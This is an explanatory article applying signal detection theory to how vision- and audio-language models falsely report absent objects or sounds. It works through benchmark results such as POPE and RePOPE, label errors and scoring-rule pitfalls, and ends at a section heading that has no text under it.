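# Signal detection theory applied to false claims and abstention in multimodal models

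## Detection theory and how a multimodal model produces an answer

Signal detection theory is a mathematical theory of yes-or-no decisions based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a radar trace contains an aircraft or a scan contains a tumour. Multimodal models, which are language models that take in images or sound along with text, face similar decisions. For example, a user might show a model a photograph of a kitchen with a table but no chair and ask, "Is there a chair?", and the model might wrongly answer "yes".

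That error could have come about in two ways. The model's processing may not separate this kitchen from kitchens that do have chairs, perhaps because the picture is dim and a shadow under the table produces the same internal signal as a chair leg. Or the evidence for a chair may have been weaker than almost any real chair would produce, and the model answered "yes" anyway because it needs very little evidence to do so. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) draws this distinction for hallucination in general, the usual word for false output that a model presents as fact. The fix depends on the cause. A better image encoder might help with the shadow, whereas the over-ready "yes" calls only for a stricter standard of evidence. One wrong answer is not enough to identify the cause, but many answers are, provided that some of the pictures contain chairs and some do not.

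### Four outcomes and a threshold

When the chair is there, "yes" is a hit and "no" is a miss. When it is not there, "yes" is a false alarm and "no" is a correct rejection. Two rates are enough to describe these four outcomes. The hit rate, H, is the share of present cases that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of absent cases that get a "yes". The rates of misses and correct rejections are 1 − H and 1 − FA.

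An evaluator needs pictures that contain the object in question and pictures that don't. The encyclopedia entry *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the example of a memory test in which a person answers "yes" to all 25 faces from an earlier list. That person scores 100% but may have an excellent memory or none at all. Similarly, a model that answers "no" to every question would pass a hallucination test that asks only about absent objects.

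The theory then supposes that each case yields a single number, the amount of evidence that the thing is present. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, where the evidence is the pressure inside the eye. In its invented figures, normal eyes range from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Similarly, photographs with chairs give more evidence of a chair on average, but a chair half hidden by a door gives little, and a bar stool in a chairless room may give a lot. The evidence therefore has two overlapping distributions, one for cases where the thing is present and one for cases where it is absent.

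The observer answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds some threshold, or criterion. H is the portion of the present distribution above the threshold, and FA is the portion of the absent distribution above it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and raising it lowers both, so the two distributions must overlap less for hits to increase while false alarms decrease.

### Recovering discrimination and threshold from two rates

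If we assume that both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and have the same standard deviation, we can work backwards from H and FA to the distributions. The calculation uses the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

Take a model with H = 0.84 and FA = 0.16. If 16% of absent cases exceed the threshold, the threshold must lie one standard deviation above the absent mean. If 84% of present cases exceed it, it must also lie one standard deviation below the present mean. The two means are therefore two standard deviations apart, with the threshold exactly halfway. The general formulas, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) set out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, are

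d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The first, d′ ("d-prime"), measures discrimination as the distance between the two means in standard deviations. It is 0 for an observer who cannot tell present from absent. Psychologists usually call it sensitivity, but in medicine that word means the hit rate. The second, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the distributions. A negative c is liberal (prone to "yes") and a positive c is conservative.

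Now compare the first model with two others, on a test where half the photographs contain a chair.

| | H | FA | Correct answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.84 | 0.16 | 84% | about 2 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.93 | 0.31 | 81% | about 2 | about −0.5 |
| Model C | 0.98 | 0.50 | 74% | about 2 | about −1 |

Model A reports a chair in 16 of every 100 photographs without one, and model B does so in 31. B fabricates chairs nearly twice as often, but its discrimination is the same. Its rates are rounded from an example by Stanislaw and Todorov, in which rates of 0.9332 and 0.3085 give a d′ of 2.00 and a c of −0.50. Model C has the rates of a hypothetical participant in Wixted's memory test. Its percentage correct is ten points lower than A's, although according to the theory it separates the two kinds of case just as well.

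Real language models show the same pattern. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, on a benchmark that tests whether a model calls an external tool only when it should. The models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on cases that call for the tool and cases that don't) was 0.65 for Gemma and 0.64 for Phi. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

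Dong and colleagues also warn that c depends on the benchmark's mix of examples. If an evaluator replaces obviously chairless scenes with scenes full of stools and benches, the absent distribution moves up and the midpoint moves with it. The measured c becomes more liberal even though the model's threshold has not changed. A c of −0.5 on two different tests therefore may not reflect the same disposition.

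When a model makes no false alarms, z(0) is minus infinity and d′ has no finite value. The usual remedies adjust the rate so that it is above zero. Wixted gives one that replaces it with 0.5/N, where N is the number of absent cases. With 50 absent pictures, the adjusted rate is 0.01 and its z is −2.33, while with 500 pictures the rate is 0.001 and its z is −3.09. Two evaluators who both observe zero false alarms could therefore report values of d′ that differ by about 0.76 because one of them used more pictures.

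### The ROC curve

H and FA describe performance at one threshold. As the threshold moves from very strict to very lenient, the pair (FA, H) traces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, from the corner where the observer never answers "yes" to the corner where the observer always does. Models A, B and C lie at three points on very nearly the same curve. An observer with no discrimination stays on the diagonal, where H equals FA, and better discrimination bows the curve towards the upper left.

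The area under the curve, AUROC, summarises discrimination without committing to any threshold. It runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect ranking, and it has a concrete meaning: pick one photograph with a chair and one without, at random, and AUROC is the probability that the one with the chair has the higher evidence score. When the two distributions are normal with equal spread,

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

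where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. A d′ of 2 gives an AUROC of 0.92.

Experimenters mostly use confidence ratings to trace the curve for a human observer. *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks* (Swets, 1986) describes the procedure. The observer rates each case on, say, a five-point scale. The analyst computes H and FA counting only the top rating as "yes", then counting the top two ratings, and so on down the scale. This yields four points on the curve from a single session.

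### When the two distributions differ in spread

The assumption of equal spread is the weaker of the two behind d′, and it often fails. Put the absent distribution at mean 0 with standard deviation 1, the present distribution at mean μ with standard deviation σ, and the threshold at k. Then z(FA) = −k and z(H) = (μ − k)/σ. Substituting the first into the second gives

z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) z(FA)

So if an analyst plots z(H) against z(FA) for many thresholds, the points fall on a straight line with slope 1/σ. This is the standard deviation of the evidence when the signal is absent divided by its standard deviation when the signal is present, so equal spread gives a slope of 1. Swets gathered such plots from vision, memory, medical imaging, weather forecasting and other fields, and found that straight lines fitted them well, mostly with slopes between 0.5 and 1.5. Four observers who tried to detect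 a flash of light had slopes of 0.71, 0.74, 0.72 and 0.89, which means their evidence varied more when the flash was present. Slopes for recognizing smells were close to 1.

More recent vision data show the same pattern. In *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) reanalysed 11 datasets in which 1,152 people judged whether a faint pattern or letter was present. On average, the present distribution was about 1.5 times as wide as the absent one. Two datasets that mixed trials of varying difficulty had relatively large ratios, as expected, since mixing easy and hard targets spreads out the evidence. There is some reason to expect the same in collections of photographs, which mix large chairs in the foreground with slivers of chair at the edge, although varied lookalikes could also widen the absent distribution. *LLMs as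 Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) fits the unequal-variance model to language models.

The replacement for d′ in such cases is d_a, which divides the distance between the means by an average of the two spreads (the root mean square). With s for the slope of the line,

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(FA)]

This reduces to d′ when s is 1, and AUROC becomes Φ(d_a/√2).

Plain d′ can substantially misstate how well an observer discriminates when σ is really 1.5. Miyoshi and colleagues work through an observer whose true d_a is 1.18. With a strict threshold, H is about 0.63 and FA is 0.16, so d′ is 1.33. With a lenient threshold, H is about 0.95 and FA is 0.84, so d′ halves to 0.67 even though the observer's discrimination hasn't changed. For a weaker observer, with a true d_a of 0.39, the lenient threshold makes both rates 0.84 and d′ exactly zero. In their datasets, d′ averaged 1.85, compared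 with 1.43 for d_a based on confidence ratings, and the overestimate tended to be larger for people with stricter thresholds.

One hit rate and one false-alarm rate are not enough to fit the unequal-variance model, which has three unknowns (the distance between the means, the ratio of spreads and the threshold). If the present distribution is 1.5 times as wide as the absent one, d_a is 1.95 for model A and 2.13 for model B, so B discriminates better even though it fabricates more. If the absent distribution is wider by the same factor, A stays at 1.95 and B drops to 1.74. The same four rates are therefore consistent with B being better than, equal to or worse than A, and only further points on the curve can settle which is true. This seriously limits claims about hallucination that rest on a single pair of rates per model, particularly when the thresholds being compared are far apart.

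### From radar to radiology

Wixted traces the idea that errors come from noise in the observer to Gustav Fechner's 1860 work on the perception of weight. The mathematics of the modern theory came from electronics. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) considered an observer who watches a fluctuating voltage and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise, and they derived the best possible receiver for several such cases. The word "receiver" in "receiver operating characteristic" comes from that setting. Peterson and Birdsall worked at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, where, according to Acoustics Today (2021), Spike Tanner applied their ideas to human perception with two younger colleagues, David Green and John Swets. Green and Swets published the standard textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, in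 1966.

In 1949, before medicine had signal detection theory, the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov write that this disagreement seemed mysterious until researchers traced part of it to differing thresholds. Radiologists then learned to read every image with a liberal threshold and to reread the positives with a conservative one. Swets moved into this field and, according to Nickerson's obituary, *John A. Swets (1928–2016)* (2017), held positions at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard Medical School. In one study, he and his colleagues had 12 radiologists rate brain scans of 136 patients on a five-point scale. Half the radiologists read computed tomography scans and half read radionuclide scans, and the team compared the two technologies by their ROC curves.

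An example from mammography applies directly to models. Swets and colleagues imagine a radiologist who calls for follow-up whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5%, with H = 0.80 and FA = 0.20. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises H to 0.95 and FA to 0.50. The radiologist then finds 15 more of every 100 cancers but also calls back 30 more of every 100 healthy women, while d′ barely changes (from 1.68 to 1.64). Which threshold is better depends on how harmful each error is and how common the disease is.

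### How an image or a recording becomes tokens

In human experiments, researchers cannot directly observe the evidence behind a listener's answer, such as how loud a tone seemed. With a language model whose internals are open to inspection, they can read, for each picture, a number that plays the same role. Understanding where this number comes from requires tracing how the model processes the picture.

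A language model operates on tokens, which are short pieces of text, each represented by a long list of numbers (a vector). A picture must also be converted into vectors, and *Vision Inference Former* (2026) describes the standard method. A neural network called a vision encoder converts the image into a sequence of vectors, the visual tokens. A small connector then maps these vectors to the size that the language model uses, and the visual tokens join the tokens of the question in a single sequence. The language model then processes "Is there a chair?" and the picture of the kitchen together.

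*Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts current designs into three groups by how they connect the image encoder to the language model. Some, such as LLaVA, project the image features straight into the language model's input, as above. Others, such as BLIP-2, first use a fixed set of learned queries to extract and compress information from the image. In the third group, which includes Flamingo, visual and textual information interact inside many of the language model's layers. In all three, the encoder limits discrimination, because the language model cannot recover a chair leg that the encoder has discarded. Many models start from encoders trained to match whole images with captions, which does not specifically optimise them for generating text.

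Models process sound in a similar way. The model in *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), which handles text, images, audio and video, first turns a recording into a log-mel spectrogram. This is a grid that records the sound's energy at each moment in each band of pitch, on scales that roughly follow human hearing. A few layers of small sliding filters shorten the grid in time and produce a fixed number of tokens per second. After the encoder has processed these tokens, the model merges neighbouring ones and projects the result to the vector size the language model uses. A short sound, such as the click of a latch, therefore occupies very few tokens.

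Models that handle video with sound have to fit both streams into one sequence. *OmniScope* (2026) takes Qwen2.5-Omni as the typical case. This model has separate encoders for vision and audio, and it cuts the video into time windows so that sights and sounds from the same moment are next to each other in the sequence. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026) reports an average of about 14,100 tokens per question on WorldSense, a video benchmark, of which 91% were visual, 8% audio and 1% text. A question about a sound therefore draws on a small part of what the model receives, although token counts do not measure influence on the answer.

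### The yes/no margin

Having processed the sequence, the language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, for how well it would continue the text. A function named softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The yes/no margin compares two of them at the position where the answer begins. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) defines it as

margin = log P(yes) − log P(no)

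Softmax divides the exponential of every logit by the same total, so the total cancels and the margin equals the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". For example, logits of 5.1 and 4.3 give a margin of 0.8, or odds of about 2.2 to 1 in favour of "yes". If the model always outputs the more probable of the two words, it answers "yes" exactly when the margin is above zero.

Zero is therefore the threshold in the model's readout, the computation that turns its internal state into an answer, but it isn't necessarily a good threshold. Suppose margins average +3 for kitchens with chairs and +1 for kitchens without, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The model discriminates fairly well, with a d′ of 2, yet it reports a chair in 84% of the kitchens without one. An evaluator who moved the threshold from 0 to +2 would turn it into Model A.

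The margin also removes the need for confidence ratings. A researcher can run a set of labelled pictures through the model once, move the cut along the recorded margins and obtain the whole ROC curve, including its slope. The margin and the corresponding probability give the same curve because, as Swets noted, any rescaling that preserves the order of the cases leaves the ROC unchanged. Commercial services that return only the words of an answer leave the evaluator with a single pair of rates. Models that write out their reasoning before answering pose another problem, because the margin then depends on that text as well as on the picture.

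The question also contributes to the margin. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026), a study of errors about object attributes, uses Bayes' rule to write the log-odds of "yes" as the sum of a visual likelihood ratio and a language prior. The ratio measures how much better the image fits "yes" than "no". The prior is the model's lean towards "yes" given the question's wording without the image. For a single question, the prior adds the same amount to every image's margin, which has the same effect as shifting the threshold. Across a benchmark that asks about different objects, the prior varies between questions. This variation can increase the overlap between the two distributions, or reduce it if the objects with higher priors are present more often.

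The study estimates the prior by feeding the model a uniform gray image and recording the margin. This is a reasonable probe, but a gray rectangle is also a picture that plainly contains no chair. A model with good vision might give it a strongly negative margin for that reason, and the estimate would then include visual evidence as if it were language bias.

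## Naming absent objects as a false alarm

When a model names a chair that isn't in a picture, the error counts towards a false-alarm rate only if the evaluator has chosen the question, the true answer and the set of pictures without chairs in advance. "Is there a chair in the image?" is clear enough for one picture, but with several, the evaluator must also specify whether one chair anywhere is enough. *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes questions about "any" and about "all" of the pictures, with two to ten pictures per question. An absent chair mentioned in a caption can't be counted this way, because there is no fixed list of objects that the model correctly left out.

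Calling a blue chair red is an attribute error, since the model has found the chair but got its colour wrong. The matching yes/no question is "Is there a red chair?", and a picture with only blue chairs is an absent case for that question. Accepting a false premise is a different error. Someone who asks "What colour is the chair?" about a picture without one assumes there is a chair, and a model might reply "brown" even if it would answer "no" when asked whether there is one. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) treats such premise-induced errors as a separate type of hallucination. The model may also be right and the test's label wrong, which happens more often than one might expect.

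### The POPE benchmark

The standard test of object existence is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They took 500 photographs from COCO, a collection in which annotators had marked 80 kinds of object, and wrote six questions for each. Three name objects that are in the picture and three name foils, meaning objects that are not. The foils come in three versions:

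- Random foils are any of the absent kinds of object.
- Popular foils are the absent objects that are most frequent in the whole collection.
- Adversarial foils are the absent objects that most often accompany the ones in the picture, such as skis in a snowboarding scene.

Each version, or split, has 1,500 questions about objects that are present and 1,500 about objects that are absent. Li and colleagues deliberately left out number, attributes and position. *H-POPE* (2024) later extended the method to attributes.

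POPE's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of the hit rate and precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right). A model that always answers "yes" has a hit rate of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of about 67%. Three of the five models that Li and colleagues tested scored close to this. One of them, the original LLaVA, answered "yes" to 95% of the questions on the random split, and only 54% of all its answers were right. But of its 139 "no" answers, 136 were correct. Its H was 0.998 and its FA 0.909, which gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about −2.1. That d′ is very rough because it depends on just three misses and assumes equal spread, but the model clearly had some ability to tell present objects from absent ones, which its accuracy barely showed.

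Li and colleagues also tried four wordings of the question on LLaVA. F1 ranged only from 66.7% to 68.7%, which they took as a sign that POPE is stable. This is weak evidence, because a model that nearly always answers "yes" will score about 67% with any wording.

### What harder foils change

*Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, October 2026) reports exact counts for a later model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table adds d′ and c, calculated from those counts out of 1,500.

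| Foils | Hits | False alarms | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,191 | 43 | 0.794 | 0.029 | 2.72 | 0.54 |
| Popular | 1,191 | 112 | 0.794 | 0.075 | 2.26 | 0.31 |
| Adversarial | 1,174 | 182 | 0.783 | 0.121 | 1.95 | 0.19 |

False alarms more than quadruple from the random split to the adversarial one, while hits barely change, as one would expect if only the absent distribution shifts. The present questions are supposed to be the same in all three splits, and the model answers one question at a time, with nothing to indicate which split it belongs to. The adversarial split has 17 fewer hits, which suggests that its file contains slightly different present questions, since the model's answers were deterministic. The threshold stays about 0.8 standard deviations below the present mean, but its distance above the absent mean falls from 1.90 standard deviations to 1.17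 because the absent mean has moved up towards it.

The fall in c from 0.54 to 0.19 therefore comes from a change in the midpoint, as Dong and colleagues warned, and not from a greater willingness to say "yes". However, popular foils are common words such as "person" and "chair", and part of their higher margin may come from the language prior, which acts like a lower threshold. Pooled counts can't separate this effect from misleading visual evidence.

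InstructBLIP, another early model, shows the same pattern with a liberal criterion. In Li and colleagues' results, its H stays at 0.93 to 0.94, while the FA implied by its share of "yes" answers rises from 0.16 to 0.31 to 0.45. Its d′ falls from 2.5 to 1.6 and its c from −0.29 to −0.68.

Jayakumar and Thilak also recorded the yes/no margin on the adversarial questions, which is the gap between the best "yes" logit and the best "no" logit. They report its mean and spread separately for hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Combining these groups gives a mean margin of +1.41 for present cases, with a standard deviation of 1.54, and −1.22 for absent cases, with a standard deviation of 0.98. The present distribution is about 1.6 times as wide, close to the ratio that Miyoshi and colleagues found in people. The model's threshold of zero is nearly halfway between the two means. The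 c of 0.19 therefore reflects the wider spread of present cases, which puts more of them on the wrong side of a central threshold, rather than caution. Correcting for the unequal spread makes little difference to measured discrimination, with d_a at about 2.0.

Foils can be much harder than POPE's. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched billions of web images for pictures in which a model reports an object that isn't there. For their benchmark, DASH-B, they kept pictures on which both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL made this error, and two people checked that the object was absent. Three other models correctly rejected about 96% of the absent cases on POPE but only 49% on DASH-B. One of them, PaliGemma2-3B, fell from 97% to 41%. Its overall accuracy implies an H of about 0.97 on DASH-B, so its c is about −1.05, compared with +0.45 on POPE's adversarial split. The pictures that do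 contain the object also differ between the two tests, so this comparison is less clean than the one between POPE's splits, but it shows how far the choice of test can move c.

Because foils are selected for their power to fool models, the resulting rate also does not estimate what users will encounter. This problem is greater in *VisER* (2026), which applies POPE-style questions to objects that a model had already mentioned in its own captions, half of them real and half invented. Accuracy was only 67.8%, with a lean towards "yes" that is almost built into the test, since the model had already named every object.

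Other designs change the pictures. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cover the object with a black patch. In this test, LLaVA-1.5-7B has a hit rate of 0.954 and a false-alarm rate of 0.51. Min and colleagues also make the object-present cases harder by choosing small or partly hidden objects, which should shift the distribution for present objects downward and so reduce hits.

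### Errors in the labels

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel all 500 of POPE's photographs. Of the questions marked "yes", 9.3% named an object that was not in the picture, such as a "motorcycle" that was really a scooter. Another 13.8% were ambiguous, for example because a teddy bear may or may not count as a bear. Of the questions marked "no", 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. Only 0.3% of the random foils were actually in the picture, compared with 2.6% of the popular and 2.2% of the adversarial ones. This makes sense because an object that usually accompanies the others in a scene is more likely to be overlooked somewhere in the background.

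A label error rate of 1.7% matters because a good model's false-alarm rate is of similar size. Augustin and colleagues looked at 137 supposed false alarms by PaliGemma on POPE. Nearly half were doubtful, since the object was in the picture in 25.5% of them and another 22.6% were ambiguous.

About 140 of the 1,500 present questions are wrongly labelled "yes", so a model with perfect vision would record at least 140 misses. Some of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 309 misses on the random split are therefore probably correct answers, and the mislabelled questions may partly explain the extra width of its present distribution.

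RePOPE corrects the wrong labels and drops the ambiguous questions. On the adversarial split, this raises Ovis2-8B's d′ from 2.4 to 3.0 and moves its c from 0.14 to −0.07, even though the model's answers are unchanged. On the random split, most models' false alarms nearly double, because the scooters and other lookalikes now count as absent and are much harder than randomly chosen foils.

Later work, including Chen, Liu and Qiu (2026) in *Mask What Matters*, has started to use the new labels. Other benchmarks have label errors too. An audit of *PVFH-Bench* found that 95.3% of its labels for present objects and 99.1% of its labels for absent objects were valid, a smaller imbalance than POPE's but in the same direction. Kisel (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, reports that correcting ImageNet's labels improves multimodal models' results by up to 10.8%, and attributes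 much of the models' apparent weakness to bad labels and flawed scoring.

### Errors in the scoring rule

Jayakumar and Thilak began their audit because LLaVA-1.5-7B scored higher in their tests than in the papers they wanted to improve on. They found one possible cause in how an evaluator reads the answer. The model's vocabulary has four tokens for "yes", with or without a capital letter and with or without a leading space, and four for "no". With their prompt, the model began its answer to all 9,000 questions with a capitalised "Yes" or "No" preceded by a space. One scoring rule instead compares the logits of lower-case "yes" and "no" without a space, which the model never produced.

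On the same adversarial outputs, this rule kept every "yes" and changed 924 of the 1,644 "no" answers to "yes". The changes produced 264 hits on questions about objects that were present and 660 false alarms on questions about absent objects.

| Scoring rule | Hits | False alarms | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the token the model produced | 1,174 | 182 | 0.783 | 0.121 | 1.95 | 0.19 |
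| Compares two tokens it never produced | 1,438 | 842 | 0.959 | 0.561 | 1.58 | −0.95 |

The evaluator's code causes all of the strong yes bias in the second row, but anyone who saw only that row would attribute the bias to the model and might try to correct it. The wrong logits carry some information, since the rule flipped 81% of the misses but only 50% of the correct rejections, so d′ falls only to 1.58. A faulty rule can therefore produce results that look like those of a moderately good model with a low threshold.

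The error lowers F1 from 82.2% to 76.1%. Six papers that propose fixes for hallucination report adversarial baselines for this model ranging from 73.5% to 82.1%, and five of them report improvements smaller than this 6.1-point drop. None of the six states its scoring rule. Differences in precision, prompt or decoding could also produce such a range, and Jayakumar and Thilak ran the model with its weights compressed to 4 bits, so these figures do not show that the improvements are artefacts.

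Scoring rules can fail completely on other models. The numbers that identify "yes" and "no" in LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary refer to different tokens in Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral. With the two-token rule, these models appeared to answer "yes" to almost every question. With all eight of LLaVA-1.5's token numbers, they appeared to score no hits. For InstructBLIP, searching the generated text for "yes" or "no" made every answer a "yes". When the evaluators looked up the right tokens for each model, all five models had an F1 between 80% and 92%.

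Even when the scoring is right, the prompt format matters. Jayakumar and Thilak put 500 adversarial questions to LLaVA-1.6-Mistral in both the LLaVA-1.5 format and the model's own chat format. With the LLaVA-1.5 format, H was 0.91 and FA was 0.18. With the model's own format, H was 0.79 and FA was 0.04. So c rose from about −0.2 to about +0.5, while F1 fell only from 87% to 86%.

### How recent models score

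*Beyond Logits* (November 2026) still uses POPE, but strong models have little room to improve on it. The table gives results for five of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested, on the adversarial split with corrected labels. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

| Model | H | FA | F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-78B | 0.93 | 0.06 | 93.1% | 3.1 | 0.04 |
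| Ovis2-8B | 0.94 | 0.08 | 92.4% | 3.0 | −0.07 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 0.90 | 0.04 | 92.2% | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 0.99 | 0.21 | 87.7% | 3.1 | −0.75 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 0.96 | 0.20 | 86.5% | 2.5 | −0.44 |

InternVL2.5-26B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama both have F1 scores near the bottom, but InternVL2.5-26B's d′ is roughly level with the best. Its low F1 comes from a liberal threshold, meaning that it reports objects as present too readily. Its d′ is uncertain because the estimate depends on only 13 misses and assumes that the signal and noise distributions have equal spread. Even so, the two models probably need different remedies. A stricter threshold could bring InternVL2.5-26B close to the leaders, whereas LLaVA-NeXT-Llama would also have to discriminate better between present and absent objects.

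GPT-4o-mini did best of the models that Augustin and colleagues tested on the harder foils of DASH-B. It correctly rejected 77% of the foils and had an overall accuracy of 86%, which implies a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about −0.5.

Published scores for larger commercial models mostly combine existence questions with other kinds. Min and colleagues tested 29 models on existence, counting, attributes and position across several pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 64.4% right and GPT-5 got 63.1%, against an average of 36.1%. Plain existence questions were the easiest, and the researchers caution that testing only those overestimates a model's robustness. Many of their questions require the model to pick an object or a picture, so d′ and c can't be calculated from overall accuracy.

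*CDH-Bench* (2026) tests newer models, but on attributes, counts and relations. On its yes/no questions, GPT-5.4 was right 93% of the time when the picture agreed with common sense and 64% when it did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88% and 90%. A model therefore need not do much worse on unusual pictures, though these figures do not measure how often either model would invent a whole object.

### When to believe a reported yes bias

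On a balanced test, a model answers "yes" more than half the time exactly when H + FA is greater than 1, which is also when c is negative. The share of "yes" answers is therefore a rough measure of c and has all the same weaknesses. LLaVA-1.5-7B has a c of +0.54 with random foils, +0.19 with adversarial foils and about −0.85 with masked objects, so whether it has a yes bias depends on the test.

A credible report needs at least H and FA, checked labels, and a stated prompt and scoring rule. Jayakumar and Thilak suggest running about 100 questions with the exact prompt, logging the first token of each answer, and confirming that the scoring rule includes every token that appears. They also ask evaluators to publish the answer to each question so that others can recompute the rates. Unlike most POPE papers, *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) reports d′ and c directly,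 for questions about whether two pictures show the same animal. It adds 0.5 to every count and 1 to every total to keep d′ finite.

Comparisons of models on identical questions are easier to trust than a verdict on one model. Neuhaus and Hein scored InternVL2.5-26B and PaliGemma2-3B on the same photographs, using the same corrected labels. InternVL2.5-26B had a higher hit rate (0.99 against 0.90) and a much higher false-alarm rate (0.21 against 0.04). If their scoring was sound, InternVL2.5-26B answers "yes" on less evidence than PaliGemma2-3B. An evaluator would need the models' margins between "yes" and "no" to find out how much of the difference would remain at a matched threshold.

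## Reporting absent sounds

Psychologists who study hallucinations run the same kind of test on people, who hear a burst of noise and answer whether it contained a voice. Moseley, Smailes and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of auditory verbal imagery on signal detection in hallucination-prone individuals*, played 120 students and staff at Durham University blocks of 80 bursts, of which 44 contained a short spoken sentence. Eight of the 44 voices were loud enough that pilot listeners had always heard them. The rest were quieter, and pilot listeners had heard them 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. In one block, participants also silently imagined saying the sentence. In that block, people prone to hallucinations were more willing to report a voice.

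The study measured that readiness with β, an alternative to c:

β = exp(½ [z(FA)² − z(H)²])

A β below 1 means a bias towards "yes". Because ln β = c × d′, β depends on discrimination (d′) as well as on the threshold (c). If a cautious listener's discrimination worsens while c stays the same, β falls, which looks like a more liberal threshold.

*Hallucinations and auditory-verbal signal detection studies* (Medcalf-Bell, Moseley and Barkus, 2026) pooled 15 such studies with 1,391 participants. Five compared psychiatric patients who hallucinate with patients who don't, and ten examined proneness to hallucinations in the general population. Effect sizes are given as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups in standard deviations. For response bias, g was −0.56 overall, −0.88 among patients and −0.43 in the general population, where a negative value means a more liberal threshold.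 Hits and false alarms both rose with proneness to hallucinations, as expected with a lower threshold. In the general population, discrimination differed much less (g = −0.17). Among patients, the estimate was +0.37 in favour of those who hallucinate, with a confidence interval that just reached zero.

The evidence for an average effect on bias is fairly strong, but the size of the effect is uncertain. It shrinks to −0.39 without the outliers and the smallest groups, and the full analysis predicts a range of −1.40 to +0.27 for a new study. The patient studies included only 210 people, and only one of these studies reported hit and false-alarm rates. The analysis also pools β with c, so some of the apparent bias could come from discrimination.

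These results make it reasonable to ask whether a model that reports absent sounds also has a low threshold, but they are not evidence that it does, or that anything in the model resembles hearing a voice. The human experiments are also hard because the voices are faint, whereas most tests of models use ordinary recordings and ask about a sound that isn't there, so their difficulty depends more on how well the sound would fit the scene.

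### Good captions and poor yes/no answers

Audio-language models answer text questions about a recording. Kuan, Huang and Lee (*Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions*, 2024) were the first to measure object hallucination in these models, using a version of POPE for sound. They wrote 15,110 questions about sounds that were in a clip. They also wrote the same number about absent sounds for each of the random, popular and adversarial versions of the test. For comparison, they built a two-step system in which a captioning model and a speech recogniser turned the clip into text and ChatGPT answered from the text alone.

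Qwen-Audio-Chat, the best of the audio-language models, wrote captions about as well as a specialised captioner. In its captions, 27.8% of the objects were unsupported, compared with 27.4% in the specialist's. But the two-step system had far higher F1 scores on the yes/no questions. Kuan and colleagues concluded that the models could process the audio but struggled to understand the questions.

They compute F1 with "no" as the positive class, so their recall equals 1 − FA, and H can then be calculated from the accuracy. The last two columns below are calculated from H and FA.

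| System | Foils | F1 | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-13B | Random | 53.1% | 0.99 | 0.63 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| SALMONN-13B | Adversarial | 34.8% | 0.99 | 0.79 | about 1.5 | about −1.6 |
| Two-step system | Random | 82.8% | 0.62 | 0.02 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Two-step system | Adversarial | 72.8% | 0.62 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Most of the gap in F1 comes from the threshold. SALMONN-13B almost never misses a sound but reports most of the absent ones, while the two-step system misses 38% of real sounds and rarely reports a randomly chosen absent one. On the random foils, both systems could lie on a single ROC curve if the distribution for present sounds were about 1.2 times as wide as the one for absent sounds. On the adversarial foils, SALMONN-13B may even discriminate better than the two-step system. That estimate is rough, because SALMONN-13B's hit rate is near 100% and the rates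 are averages over five wordings of the question, whose F1 scores varied a lot. Still, a model that understands the question but has a very low threshold would also write decent captions and answer "yes" too often.

### HalluAudio

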